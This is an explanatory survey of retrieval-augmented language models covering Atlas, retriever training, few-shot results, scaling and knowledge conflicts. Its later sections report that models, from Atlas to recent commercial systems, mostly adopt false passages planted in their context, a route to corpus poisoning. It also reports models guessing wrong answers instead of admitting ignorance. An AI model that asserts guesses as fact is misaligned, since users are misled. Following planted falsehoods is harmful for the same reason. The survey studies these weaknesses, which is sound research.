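One method that takes less computation is to retrieve more passages than needed from the stale index and rescore only those with the current retriever. Rescoring ten times as many passages as the reader uses adds about 10% to the computation. Query-side fine-tuning avoids this extra computation altogether. It freezes the passage encoder and trains only a separate copy for questions, so the stored vectors remain valid. The retriever can still learn to place a question nearer to the passages that help answer it.

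With 64 examples, query-side fine-tuning scored 45.0% on Natural Questions, slightly better than the 44.3% from training both encoders. Izacard and colleagues suggest that adjusting less of the model reduces overfitting, or learning quirks of the few examples. With 1,024 examples, training both encoders was better, at 47.0% against 44.9%. Scores were much lower when the retriever stayed fixed during fine-tuning, at 36.8% with 64 examples and 38.0% with 1,024.

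The computation needed to refresh the index still shapes newer designs. *CLaRa* (2025) trains retrieval and answering together with a single loss, but searches over compressed document vectors that stay frozen. According to *Beyond Relevance*, in most systems where a model plans its own searches, training improves only the queries and the reasoning, not the retriever.

### What each part contributes

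Izacard and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to find out what each contributed. All the versions below used a T5 with 3 billion parameters, and those that retrieved passages used the Wikipedia index. The figures are percentages of correct answers after fine-tuning on 64 or 1,024 examples. The last four rows show versions that trained the retriever together with the reader, each with a different loss.

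| Version | Natural Questions, 64 | FEVER, 64 | Natural Questions, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.5 | 59.0 | 10.7 |
| Retrieval without joint pre-training | 9.0 | 67.0 | 9.9 |
| Pre-training with a fixed retriever | 39.9 | 72.4 | 45.3 |
| Attention distillation | 40.9 | 73.8 | 46.2 |
| EMDR² | 43.3 | 72.1 | 44.9 |
| Perplexity distillation | 45.0 | 77.0 | 44.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 41.8 | 74.4 | 47.1 |

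Adding retrieval to a reader that had not been pre-trained with it raised the score on Natural Questions only from 6.5% to 9.0%. Pre-training the reader with retrieved passages raised it to 39.9%, even though the retriever stayed the same throughout pre-training, so most of the improvement must have come from the reader. Extra training at filling gaps in text can't explain the gain, because the closed-book model had trained on the same text. Training the retriever as well added at most another 5 points with 64 examples. With 1,024 examples it added less than 2, and two of the losses used to train the retriever gave slightly worse results than keeping it fixed.

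Izacard and colleagues conclude that pre-training mainly teaches the reader to use and combine information from passages, and the table supports this well. Their conclusion also helps explain how 64 examples can be enough, because the reader can already use passages and only has to learn what kind of answer the task requires.

The differences between the four losses are less informative. Izacard and colleagues saw no consistent winner and chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than attention distillation and EMDR² and needed less compute than leave-one-out. What appears to be nearly the same setup scored 45.0% on Natural Questions in this comparison and 42.7% in another of theirs, so gaps of two or three points may be chance. Sachan and colleagues had earlier tried a loss very close to perplexity distillation and found it less stable than their own loss, EMDR². It came within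 2 points of EMDR² on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but on WebQuestions, a smaller dataset, it scored 28.8% and EMDR² scored 49.9%.

Joint pre-training mattered less for the reader in REALM than in Atlas. Guu and colleagues undid REALM's joint pre-training for one component at a time and then fine-tuned the system. Accuracy fell from 38.2% to 37.4% without the reader's joint pre-training, but to 35.3% without the retriever's. This is probably because REALM's fine-tuning used 79,000 questions, enough for a reader to learn to use passages at that stage, and because its starting retriever was weak. Before fine-tuning, that retriever's top five passages contained the answer for only 13.9% of questions, compared with 38.5% after joint pre-training. Atlas started with Contriever, which was already a good retriever.

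Experiments on newer models fit this explanation. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned systems built on Llama 3 and Mistral, two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, training the reader alone raised exact match from 10.3% to 28.4%, while training the retriever alone raised it to 11.1%. Part of the reader's gain may come from learning to give shorter answers, because exact match penalises wordy ones. The retriever mattered more on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, where training only the reader gave 32.1% and training both together gave up to 41.6%. Training the two separately worked about as well as training them jointly and took less computation, but it required labelled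 passages.

*Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) found something similar in machine translation. On a collection of idioms, the standard retriever already returned a correct and useful entry about 95% of the time, and training raised that only to 97 or 98%. Training the retriever separately worked better than training it jointly with the translator. The paper's explanation is that joint training spreads one reward over many word choices and only a few document choices, so the retriever gets a weak signal.

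### Wikipedia or the web

Izacard and colleagues also varied the texts used in pre-training, then fine-tuned every version with a Wikipedia index. The version that trained on Wikipedia text and searched Wikipedia during pre-training scored 42.7% on Natural Questions with 64 examples. The version that used web pages for both scored 38.4%, and the one that trained on Wikipedia text while searching the web scored lowest, at 32.9%.

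They suggest that Wikipedia has an advantage because the test tasks are based on it, and because it may contain more good information per passage. For the worst combination, they suspect that web pages were often irrelevant to gaps in Wikipedia articles, so the reader got less training in using retrieved passages. FEVER doesn't fit this explanation well, since the same combination scored highest there, with 72.1% against 69.7% for Wikipedia alone.

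### From using passages to trusting them

Pre-training can teach the reader to trust retrieved passages as well as use them, through the reader's own loss. This loss falls whenever relying on the passages makes the training answer more probable, so the reader should learn to rely on them about as much as doing so helped predict the answer during training. The retriever's losses can't teach this trust directly, because they leave the reader unchanged.

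Guu and colleagues note that if the retriever starts out poor, it returns documents unrelated to the text, and the reader learns to ignore them. The retriever then gets no useful signal and can't improve. They avoided this by training the retriever on a simpler task first.

Training a model with passages doesn't automatically make it trust them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues found in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) that popular question-answering models of the time relied too much on memorised answers when a passage contradicted them. That trust seems to depend on the training examples. According to earlier research cited in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), fine-tuning on many questions that a model can already answer strengthens its reliance on memory, since it can get those right without the passage. The paper's own method trains on passages that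 contradict what the model knows and treats the passage's answer as correct. This encourages the model to follow the text it is given, whether or not that text is true.

The most direct test is *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with varying amounts of accompanying text. Models trained with more text became more accurate when the text at test time supported the right answer, but generally less accurate when that text was missing or contradicted the right answer. The pattern held across all four subjects and all model sizes.

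This is expected if training with helpful passages teaches a reader to rely on passages in general. The reader would need training examples that pair false passages with true answers to learn when not to rely on them. It gets such examples only when the retriever happens to return a false passage or someone adds one deliberately. Sachan and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system like theirs could be more prone to fake answers if an attacker changed its documents.

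## What retrieval adds when training examples are few

Atlas was the first strong evidence that a model could keep most of its facts in an index and still learn a task from a few examples. After fine-tuning on 64 questions from Natural Questions, its 11-billion-parameter version answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6%. These results are from 2022, and all the models compared are now obsolete.

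### Atlas against larger models

The table compares Atlas with closed-book models of its time by percentage of correct answers. The column headings give the number of examples (per subject for MMLU).

| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions, 64 | TriviaQA, 64 | MMLU, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 29.9 | 71.2 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 28.2 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 35.5 | 72.3 | 67.5 |
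| PaLM | 540 billion | 39.6 | 81.4 | – |
| Atlas | 11 billion | 42.4 | 84.7 | 47.9 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on the examples, whereas the other models only had them in the prompt. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the result, since a closed-book T5 with the same fine-tuning scored 6.5% on Natural Questions in the smaller tests described above. But nobody reported PaLM's score after fine-tuning on the same 64 questions, so Atlas's three-point lead is weak evidence that it was the better model. It matters more that Atlas performed comparably with about a fiftieth of PaLM's parameters and training compute.

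The score also depends on the date of the index. Atlas scored 45.1% when it searched only Wikipedia from December 2018, and 41.3% when it searched only Wikipedia from December 2021. The questions and accepted answers in Natural Questions date from around the time of the older copy, so a more current encyclopedia can lower the score. For the question of when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham, for example, the expected answer is 2018, although Ireland won there again in 2022.

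Another experiment tested what Atlas learned from its examples and what it looked up. Izacard and colleagues collected questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal, then Everton). They fine-tuned Atlas on 248 of them with the 2017 answers. Given a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, it got 57.7% of the 2017 test answers right. When they swapped in a 2020 copy without further training, it gave the 2020 answer for 53.1% of the questions. A closed-book T5 of the same size, trained on the same examples, got 12.1% right for 2017 and 2.9% for 2020. The examples evidently taught Atlas what kind of answer to give, and most of the answers came from the copy of Wikipedia.

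On FEVER, the fact-checking test, Atlas scored 56.2% with 15 examples, five for each of the three labels, and Gopher scored 51.1%. With 64 examples Atlas reached 64.3%, and with the full training set 78.0%. (The higher FEVER scores in the previous section come from KILT's version of the test, which is not comparable.)

Some tasks need many more examples than others. In entity linking (matching a name to its Wikipedia page), Atlas scored 66.5% with 64 examples and 90.6% with the full training set. On KILT's version of FEVER, using the full training set raised the score only from 87.1% to 93.5%. Entity linking probably gains more because it involves many conventions about page titles, which 64 examples can't cover.

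### Facts and reasoning on MMLU

Atlas did much worse on MMLU, the exam-style test, where Chinchilla beat it by almost 20 points. Even its small lead over GPT-3 depended on a correction. Atlas answers with a letter from A to D, and after little training it favoured some letters regardless of the question. Izacard and colleagues therefore ran each question four times, rotating the options among the letters, and added up the probabilities. This raised the score from 43.4% to 47.9% with five examples per subject, and from 36.8% to 47.1% with none. With the correction, then, the five examples added less than a point. Training one model on all 285 examples from the 57 subjects gave 56.6%.

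Chinchilla probably led Atlas on MMLU because it had more usable knowledge as well as better reasoning, which many of the questions require and retrieval doesn't supply. Better reasoning alone doesn't easily explain why Chinchilla led by 25 points in the social sciences but by only 16 in science, technology and mathematics, where calculation matters most. Chinchilla could also draw on everything in its weights at once, while Atlas had a smaller memory and only the passages its retriever found.

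Retrieval still helped. Without the correction for letter bias, Atlas beat a closed-book T5 of the same size by 7.3 points with five examples per subject and by 12.9 points with the pooled examples.

To see how retrieval helped, Izacard and colleagues read the passages Atlas had retrieved for 50 questions it answered correctly. For 26% of the questions, a passage stated everything needed to answer. For another 44%, the passages gave at least some useful background, such as the context of a quotation or a figure that ruled out some of the options. For 28%, they found nothing that obviously helped. For the remaining question (2%), a passage contained the exam question and its answer.

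They also counted how often the text of the correct option appeared in the retrieved passages. Accuracy was 55% when it didn't appear and 77% when it appeared more than 15 times. This is consistent with Atlas using the passages but doesn't prove that it did, because the model may already know an answer that many web pages mention. The hand check covered only correct answers, so it can't show whether the passages were any less helpful when Atlas was wrong.

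Since the exam question was found on the web, Atlas may have been copying answers. Izacard and colleagues looked for passages that repeated at least 75% of a question in one unbroken run of words. After checking these by hand, they estimated that 2.8% of the test questions had leaked into the web part of the index. When they removed the suspect passages and reran the test, the score fell from 56.4% to 55.8%. The method would miss reworded questions, but the leakage it found explains very little of Atlas's score. The same check is much harder for a closed-book model, because nobody can remove a page from its weights and rerun the test.

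### Putting the passages in the prompt

The other way to combine retrieval with a few examples is to put the retrieved text and the examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues did this using Google Search and Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022).

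The researchers sent each question to Google word for word, downloaded the top 20 pages and cut them into paragraphs of six sentences. A simple word-matching method picked the 50 best paragraphs. Each prompt contained 15 worked examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and its answer, followed by one of the 50 paragraphs and the new question. Gopher wrote four candidate answers for each paragraph, for a total of 200 per question.

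The obvious way to choose among the candidate answers is to take the one to which Gopher gave the highest probability, p(a | q, p), where a is the answer, q the question and p the paragraph. This scored 32.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 25.8% for the best of 200 closed-book answers. Combining this probability with several others raised the score to 38.4%. The most useful addition was p(q | a, p), the probability of the question given the paragraph and the proposed answer. Suppose the question is how many episodes the second season of *Breaking Bad* has, and the paragraph gives the number for the third season. Gopher might well copy that number. But the paragraph and the number make a question about the third season more likely than one about the second, so this candidate gets a lower score.

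Choosing well among many paragraphs mattered more than having one. When Gopher was given a single paragraph and produced a single answer, search raised accuracy only from 21.7% to 23.1%. The right answer appeared somewhere in the 50 paragraphs for 85% of the questions, far more than Gopher answered correctly. Even with evidence marked by human annotators, Gopher scored only 61.7%. Strict exact-match scoring must explain some of the missing points, but many errors clearly came from reading and choosing rather than searching.

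Search helped small models a great deal on Natural Questions, where a 7-billion-parameter model with five paragraphs per question beat closed-book Gopher, which is 40 times its size. But search did little for models with 1 billion parameters or fewer on FEVER and on StrategyQA, which has questions such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater. Those models were near chance on both tests when closed-book. The 7-billion-parameter model gained somewhat, and Gopher rose from 44.5% to 57.2% on FEVER and from 61.0% to 66.2% on StrategyQA. These results are better evidence than the MMLU results that retrieval can't replace reasoning, because the models belong to one family and differ mainly in size.

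These results also allow a fairer comparison with Atlas, since both systems now have retrieval. With the same 15 examples and 50 passages per question, Atlas scored 38.7% on Natural Questions and Gopher's best method scored 38.4%. Gopher had to run 450 times per question to reach that score, so Atlas used only a tiny fraction of the computation to answer. But Atlas needed special pre-training and separate fine-tuning for each task, while the prompting method works with almost any language model.

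Atlas, which was pre-trained to fill gaps in text, was poor at learning from examples in a prompt. RAVEN, a 2023 successor, addressed this by also pre-training the model to continue text. It also placed different examples alongside different passages, so the reader model could use more examples than would fit next to any one passage.

Search products now mostly use prompting, but fine-tuning and prompting may have more in common than they seem to. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, study a very simple model that predicts

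y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

where x₁ represents the question, x₂ represents the retrieved text, and W₁ and W₂ are weights. One step of fine-tuning on a few examples would change the weights by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, and so shift the prediction by ΔW₁x₁ + ΔW₂x₂. They prove that a simplified attention layer can produce exactly this shift just by processing the examples as input, with no change to its own weights. The match becomes less reliable in more realistic networks, especially on data with extreme values, and Li and colleagues don't claim that large language models work this way.

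They used the idea to build a compromise between the two methods. A small extra network takes a few examples with their retrieved passages and predicts the weight changes that a short fine-tuning would make to a module added to the reader. The retriever and the reader's original weights stay the same. Across seven question-answering tests, this beat the same system without the predicted changes and came close to actual fine-tuning, with much less computation per question. However, the extra network needed prior training on five of those seven datasets, so the system as a whole was trained on far more than a few examples.

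### Pre-training or retrieval

If facts can be stored either in the weights or in an index, how much text should go into each? In April 2026, Singh and colleagues tested this by training language models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built indexes of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection and gave each model the top five passages. They then fitted a formula to the results on nine tests:

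L = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/(10N))^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L measures how badly the model predicts the right answer, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the index. P(N, D) is the value of L without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. The constants C, δ and ζ differ from test to test, but η took the highest value the researchers allowed in all nine tests. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so a model a tenth of the size gains about four times as much from the same index if both models were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

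With a small index of one token per model parameter, or a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, the models typically got 91% of the largest improvement that Singh and colleagues saw with any index. This probably doesn't hold for obscure facts. A random billion tokens of web text will contain something on most subjects but will often lack the page that gives a particular date. When the researchers read the retrieved passages, they found that many were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer.

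They also estimated how much extra pre-training would give the same improvement as an index. Below about five training tokens per parameter, a token in the index helped less than a token of pre-training. Above that point it helped more, because further pre-training brought smaller and smaller improvements. Even then, the total gain from retrieval could be small, and for the 3-billion-parameter model each additional billion index tokens helped very little.

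Larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval on all six multiple-choice tests where the researchers could fit the formula to accuracy. This is compatible with the earlier results, which suggest that retrieval mainly helps small models, because an answer can stay wrong even when the right option becomes much more probable. Suppose a passage raises a small model's probability for the right option from 1% to 4% while a wrong option stays at 10%. The probability has quadrupled, but the answer is still wrong. A larger model that goes from 30% to 40% has a smaller relative gain, but its answer becomes right if the best wrong option is at 35%.

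Retrieval hardly changed mathematics results. For a set of school-level word problems, the index returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and the problems already contained the facts needed to solve them. A single retrieved detail sometimes helped with factual questions. One model changed the date of the last Moon landing from "200 years ago" to 1972 after retrieving an Apollo timeline. But exact-match scores on Natural Questions barely changed overall, so the accuracy results depend on multiple-choice tests.

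The study probably underestimates what retrieval can do. It used one fixed retriever, and its readers were not trained with retrieved passages, although such training accounted for most of the gain in Atlas's ablations. The study also reports tokens rather than computation. Turning the largest index for the smallest model into vectors took about 12 times as much computation as training that model, but for the 3-billion-parameter model it took about a quarter as much as training.

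### What the largest models still don't know

Today's leading models are far larger than any of these and can recall many more facts. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures recall of facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in autumn 2026, at 79%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so it exaggerates how often such a model would fail in ordinary use, but a fifth is still a lot for the best model to miss.

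The test also measures how often a model guesses. What Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This measure is the share of the model's failures in which it stated something false instead of replying "I don't know." Claude Fable 5.2 guesses often, even though it is the most accurate model. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly.

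Guessing has become less common in some models. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, have the lowest rates, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing on tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, since a model then loses nothing by answering every question.

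Large models therefore still have gaps that retrieval could fill, in addition to everything that happened after their training ended. A system that searches only when the model answers "I don't know" will miss these gaps whenever the model guesses, and will pass the guess on to the user.

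## When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training

When Izacard and colleagues replaced Atlas's 2017 copy of Wikipedia with a 2020 copy, its answers changed to match the new text. When it could search only the 2017 copy, a version trained on 2020 answers still gave the outdated 2017 answer 50.1% of the time and the 2020 answer only 4.2% of the time.

In the backward swap, Atlas followed an outdated encyclopedia almost as readily as a current one, which shows a drawback of being easy to update. An edit that names the wrong club for a footballer can presumably change its answer just as a true update does, because the reader model treats both as text that differs from what it learned in training.

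This argument has limits. The swap replaced every article at once, whereas someone who plants a false page adds it to a corpus that still contains the true ones. Some facts also change more often than others. Footballers often move between clubs, so a reader has to accept news of transfers to stay current. Sweden's capital hasn't changed for centuries, so a reader could reject any passage that names a new one and miss few real updates. To stay current, a reader therefore only has to be open to false claims that could plausibly be news.

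The swap is also weak evidence of what happens when the model has learned the answer in training. The closed-book T5 got few of these questions right, so on most of them Atlas probably had no firmly learned answer for the new text to contradict.

The answers used in fine-tuning still had some effect. With the same 2020 copy of Wikipedia, Atlas gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions after fine-tuning on 2017 answers, but to only 3.5% after fine-tuning on 2020 answers. The test questions were not among the training questions, so Atlas can't simply have memorised these answers during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 2017 answers may have made it rely a little more on information from pre-training, which was closer to the 2017 answers.

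On Natural Questions, too, Atlas scored lower with a newer copy of Wikipedia after training on 64 examples. Even after training on the full set, which has tens of thousands of answers from around 2018, its score fell from 64.0% with the December 2018 copy to 59.6% with the 2021 copy. The newer text still led Atlas away from the answers that the test accepts.

### Relevance and copying inside Atlas

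In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) tested how Atlas responds when a passage contradicts an answer it can give without retrieval. They kept only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage. For each question, they wrote a one-sentence passage and replaced the true answer with another of the same kind, such as one city with another. Atlas mostly gave the false answer.

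It didn't always do so, however. The table shows how Atlas answered a question about the capital of Sweden when the passage varied.

| Content of the passage | Atlas's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became well known in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan became well known (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
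| Milan became the capital (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

Atlas answered from what it had learned in training when the passage did not mention Sweden. But the passage about Milan becoming well known in Sweden contains no claim that Milan is the capital, and Atlas gave the false answer a higher probability with this passage than with any other. This is a single question, but it suggests that whether Atlas uses a passage depends on something much cruder than whether the passage answers the question.

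Farahani and Johansson then looked for the parts of the network responsible, using causal mediation analysis. This method measures how much of a cause's effect passes through one part of a system. Their outcome is

Y = log [P(false answer | passage) / P(true answer | passage)]

which is positive when Atlas prefers the false answer. The total effect is the amount by which Y rises when the false name replaces the true one. To find the contribution of one part, they ran Atlas on the original passage again, but overwrote its internal vectors at one position and a few layers with the vectors they had saved from the altered passage. The rise in Y is the indirect effect of that part:

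total effect = Y(altered passage) − Y(original passage)

indirect effect = Y(original passage, one part taken from the altered run) − Y(original passage)

Suppose the model gives Stockholm a probability of 0.84 and Milan 0.001 with the original passage, and Stockholm 0.02 and Milan 0.95 with the altered one. Changing the passage raises Y from −6.7 to 3.9, a total effect of 10.6. If overwriting only the vectors for the city's name raises Y to −2.7, those vectors have an indirect effect of 4, more than a third of the total.

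In the measurements, the vectors for the answer's name had by far the largest indirect effect, and those at other positions had almost none. Blocking the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network weakened the effect much more than blocking attention did. Farahani and Johansson think these layers convert the name into a form that the decoder can write out, a mechanism they call copying.

In a second experiment, they left the false name in place and added random noise to the vectors for the subject ("Sweden") or for the relation ("capital of"). They restored the clean vectors one part at a time and measured how far Y moved back towards the false answer. The subject and the relation mattered about equally, mainly in the early layers, and the answer's name became important in later layers. Farahani and Johansson conclude that Atlas first evaluates whether the passage is relevant and, if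 it is, copies the answer.

"Evaluates" may be too strong a word, because the results would look much the same if Atlas copied a suitable name whenever enough words in the passage matched the question. Either way, the experiments showed no sign of a step that compares the passage's claim with what Atlas remembers. The study covers one model and very short passages, though a check with passages from Atlas's own retriever gave similar results.

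### Stubborn models and gullible ones

Earlier work had made readers look much more stubborn. Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the right answer and replaced it with a random name of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany, and the model still answered "Germany". To measure how often this happened, they defined the memorisation ratio

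M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of questions for which the model kept its original answer and p_s is the share for which it gave the substitute. Only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change count.

A T5 reader given one passage had a ratio of 27.1% on questions whose answers had also appeared in its fine-tuning data, so even there it gave the answer in the text more than twice as often as the one from memory. On questions whose answers had not appeared in that data, the ratio was 1.5%, which suggests that the model relied on memory largely for answers it had seen in fine-tuning. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

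Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with a Fusion-in-Decoder reader and changed the answer in every passage that contained it. The ratio on Natural Questions was 14.1% when the reader used one passage and 3.6% when it used 100.

How much a reader relies on memory depends on how it was trained, rather than on how many passages it is shown. When Chen and colleagues took a reader trained with 100 passages per question and showed it only one, the ratio was even lower, at 1.5%. The 100 passages contained the right answer for 88.7% of questions, while the single passage contained it for only 48.5%. A reader trained with one passage per question therefore often had to answer without support from the text, and learned to use its memory. Longpre and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the quality of the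 retriever during training. They also reduced this reliance on memory by adding passages with swapped answers to the training data, which cut the ratio on familiar questions from 27.1% to 1.9%.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the idea that such readers copy. For a question about the last time the Buffalo Bills won their division, they changed a sentence so that the 1995 team "did not win" it. When they negated every sentence containing the original answer in this way, the reader still gave that answer to 71% of the questions. Memory might explain some of this, but the reader was probably copying a likely-looking answer without processing the "not", since it hardly ever gave the original answer once the name or date had disappeared from the passages.

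Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first asked each model for an answer and an explanation, and kept the cases in which it gave the same answer after rereading its explanation. They then presented two kinds of false evidence. The first was a crude swap, such as a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", and it may well have recognized the swap from the mention of the monument. For the second kind, they had ChatGPT write a whole passage supporting a false answer. One such passage described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and the seat of government.

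The models tended to keep their own answer when the contradicting passage was made by a crude word swap, and to give it up when the passage was fluent. GPT-4 kept its answer in only 8.9% of cases when two fluent passages contradicted it, but in 65.4% when one passage contradicted it and another supported it.

The table compares these results, all given as memorisation ratios. The 68% comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it. The reader gave the original answer to 52% of the questions and the substitute to 25%.

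| Study | Reader | False text | Supporting text | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | T5, familiar answers | Crude, one passage | None | 27.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Trained with one passage | Crude, one passage | None | 14.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Trained with 100 passages | Crude, all relevant passages | None | 3.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Trained with 100 passages | Crude, half the relevant passages | The other half | 68 |
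| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 | Fluent, two passages | None | 8.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 | Fluent, one passage | One passage | 65.4 |

The biggest difference is between models given some text that supports their memory and models given none. Both groups of researchers think that memory determines the answer when the text supports both sides. But the passages themselves may also explain the difference. In the GPT-4 test, the model had written the supporting passage itself, which may have made it more likely to accept it. In the Fusion-in-Decoder experiment, the unaltered passages may simply have made more sense than the altered ones. Chen and colleagues did find a weaker preference for the original answer when they used more realistic alternatives.

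The fluency of a false passage seems to matter mostly for general-purpose models. A model that has learned to copy from passages accepts crude swaps, whereas one like GPT-4 may detect that something is wrong. Xie and colleagues found that larger models resisted crude swaps more, perhaps because they are better at recognizing incoherent text. If so, larger size would not help a model resist well-written falsehoods.

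### How recent models behave

Newer models accept even a claim given without evidence. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions from PopQA. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate, at about 85%.

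Gaps in what the models had learned explain little of this result. Many of the questions were obscure, and the models got only 40 to 62% of them right without any added text, so a false sentence often contradicted nothing the model had learned. But when the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it gave up that answer for 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right, almost the same share as for those it had got wrong.

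The models followed the false sentence less often when the earlier answer appeared as their own turn in a conversation and the user then said that a new source disagreed. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. Claude's rate was 95.3% for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.7% for those with the most.

Instructions made the largest difference. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%. Even with this warning, the two open-weight models followed it much more often, Llama in 50.6% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

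The best commercial models can therefore disregard a false text, so their deference is largely a default. That default may even be reasonable here, because a user who writes that a certain person directed a film and then asks who directed it may seem to be setting a premise or a reading exercise. Search products present retrieved text differently, so the figures near 100% probably don't carry over directly to them.

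A warning works less well against a longer and more plausible text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told models to rely on their own knowledge and added a passage as a distraction. One question was about what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believed that a boulder made them, the plausible alternative was the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one was a dance party. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the answer that matched its own belief 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when the passage gave an implausible alternative, and only 33.7% when it gave a plausible one.

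The drop to 33.7% probably overstates how easily GPT-5.2 is misled, because the plausible alternatives came from datasets in which a question has more than one defensible answer. A model that changes its answer about the grooves on Phobos is not necessarily wrong, but it has still failed to follow the instruction. GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the opposite instruction. When Sun and colleagues told it to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its own answers.

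Researchers can study open-weight models in the most detail because they can read the probability of each answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 of these models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on prompts such as one that states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the answer they had learned in training more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found, but this was partly because smaller models had learned fewer of the answers. The smallest models could not say who wrote the books in the test even when nothing contradicted the right answer.

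Replacing the one-line falsehood with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the false claim, by a median of 19 percentage points. This supports Xie and colleagues' finding across a much wider range of models. Most other patterns were less consistent. Learned facts about well-known countries were harder to override in 17 of the models, but not in the largest one. Training raw models to be assistants made Qwen3 models follow the text more, by 12.7 points on average, but made Ministral-3 models follow it less, by 20.9 points.

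The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format. It did so 95.0% of the time when an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question. Perhaps "of course" makes the text look like a correction of the false statement. Adding an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the falsehood and the question made one older model follow the falsehood 93% of the time, up from 29%, but made several newer models follow it less often.

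Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models raw text to continue, without the chat format that assistants are trained on, so everyday users may see less variation between prompts. Still, a figure for how far a model trusts its documents is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

A model's response to a contradicting passage also means little unless we know how the model would have answered with no passage. *Three Regimes* used the same questions for every model, whether or not the model had learned the answers. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) first asks each model every question five times with no passage, so that the later passage contradicts knowledge the model has demonstrated.

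### When the text should win

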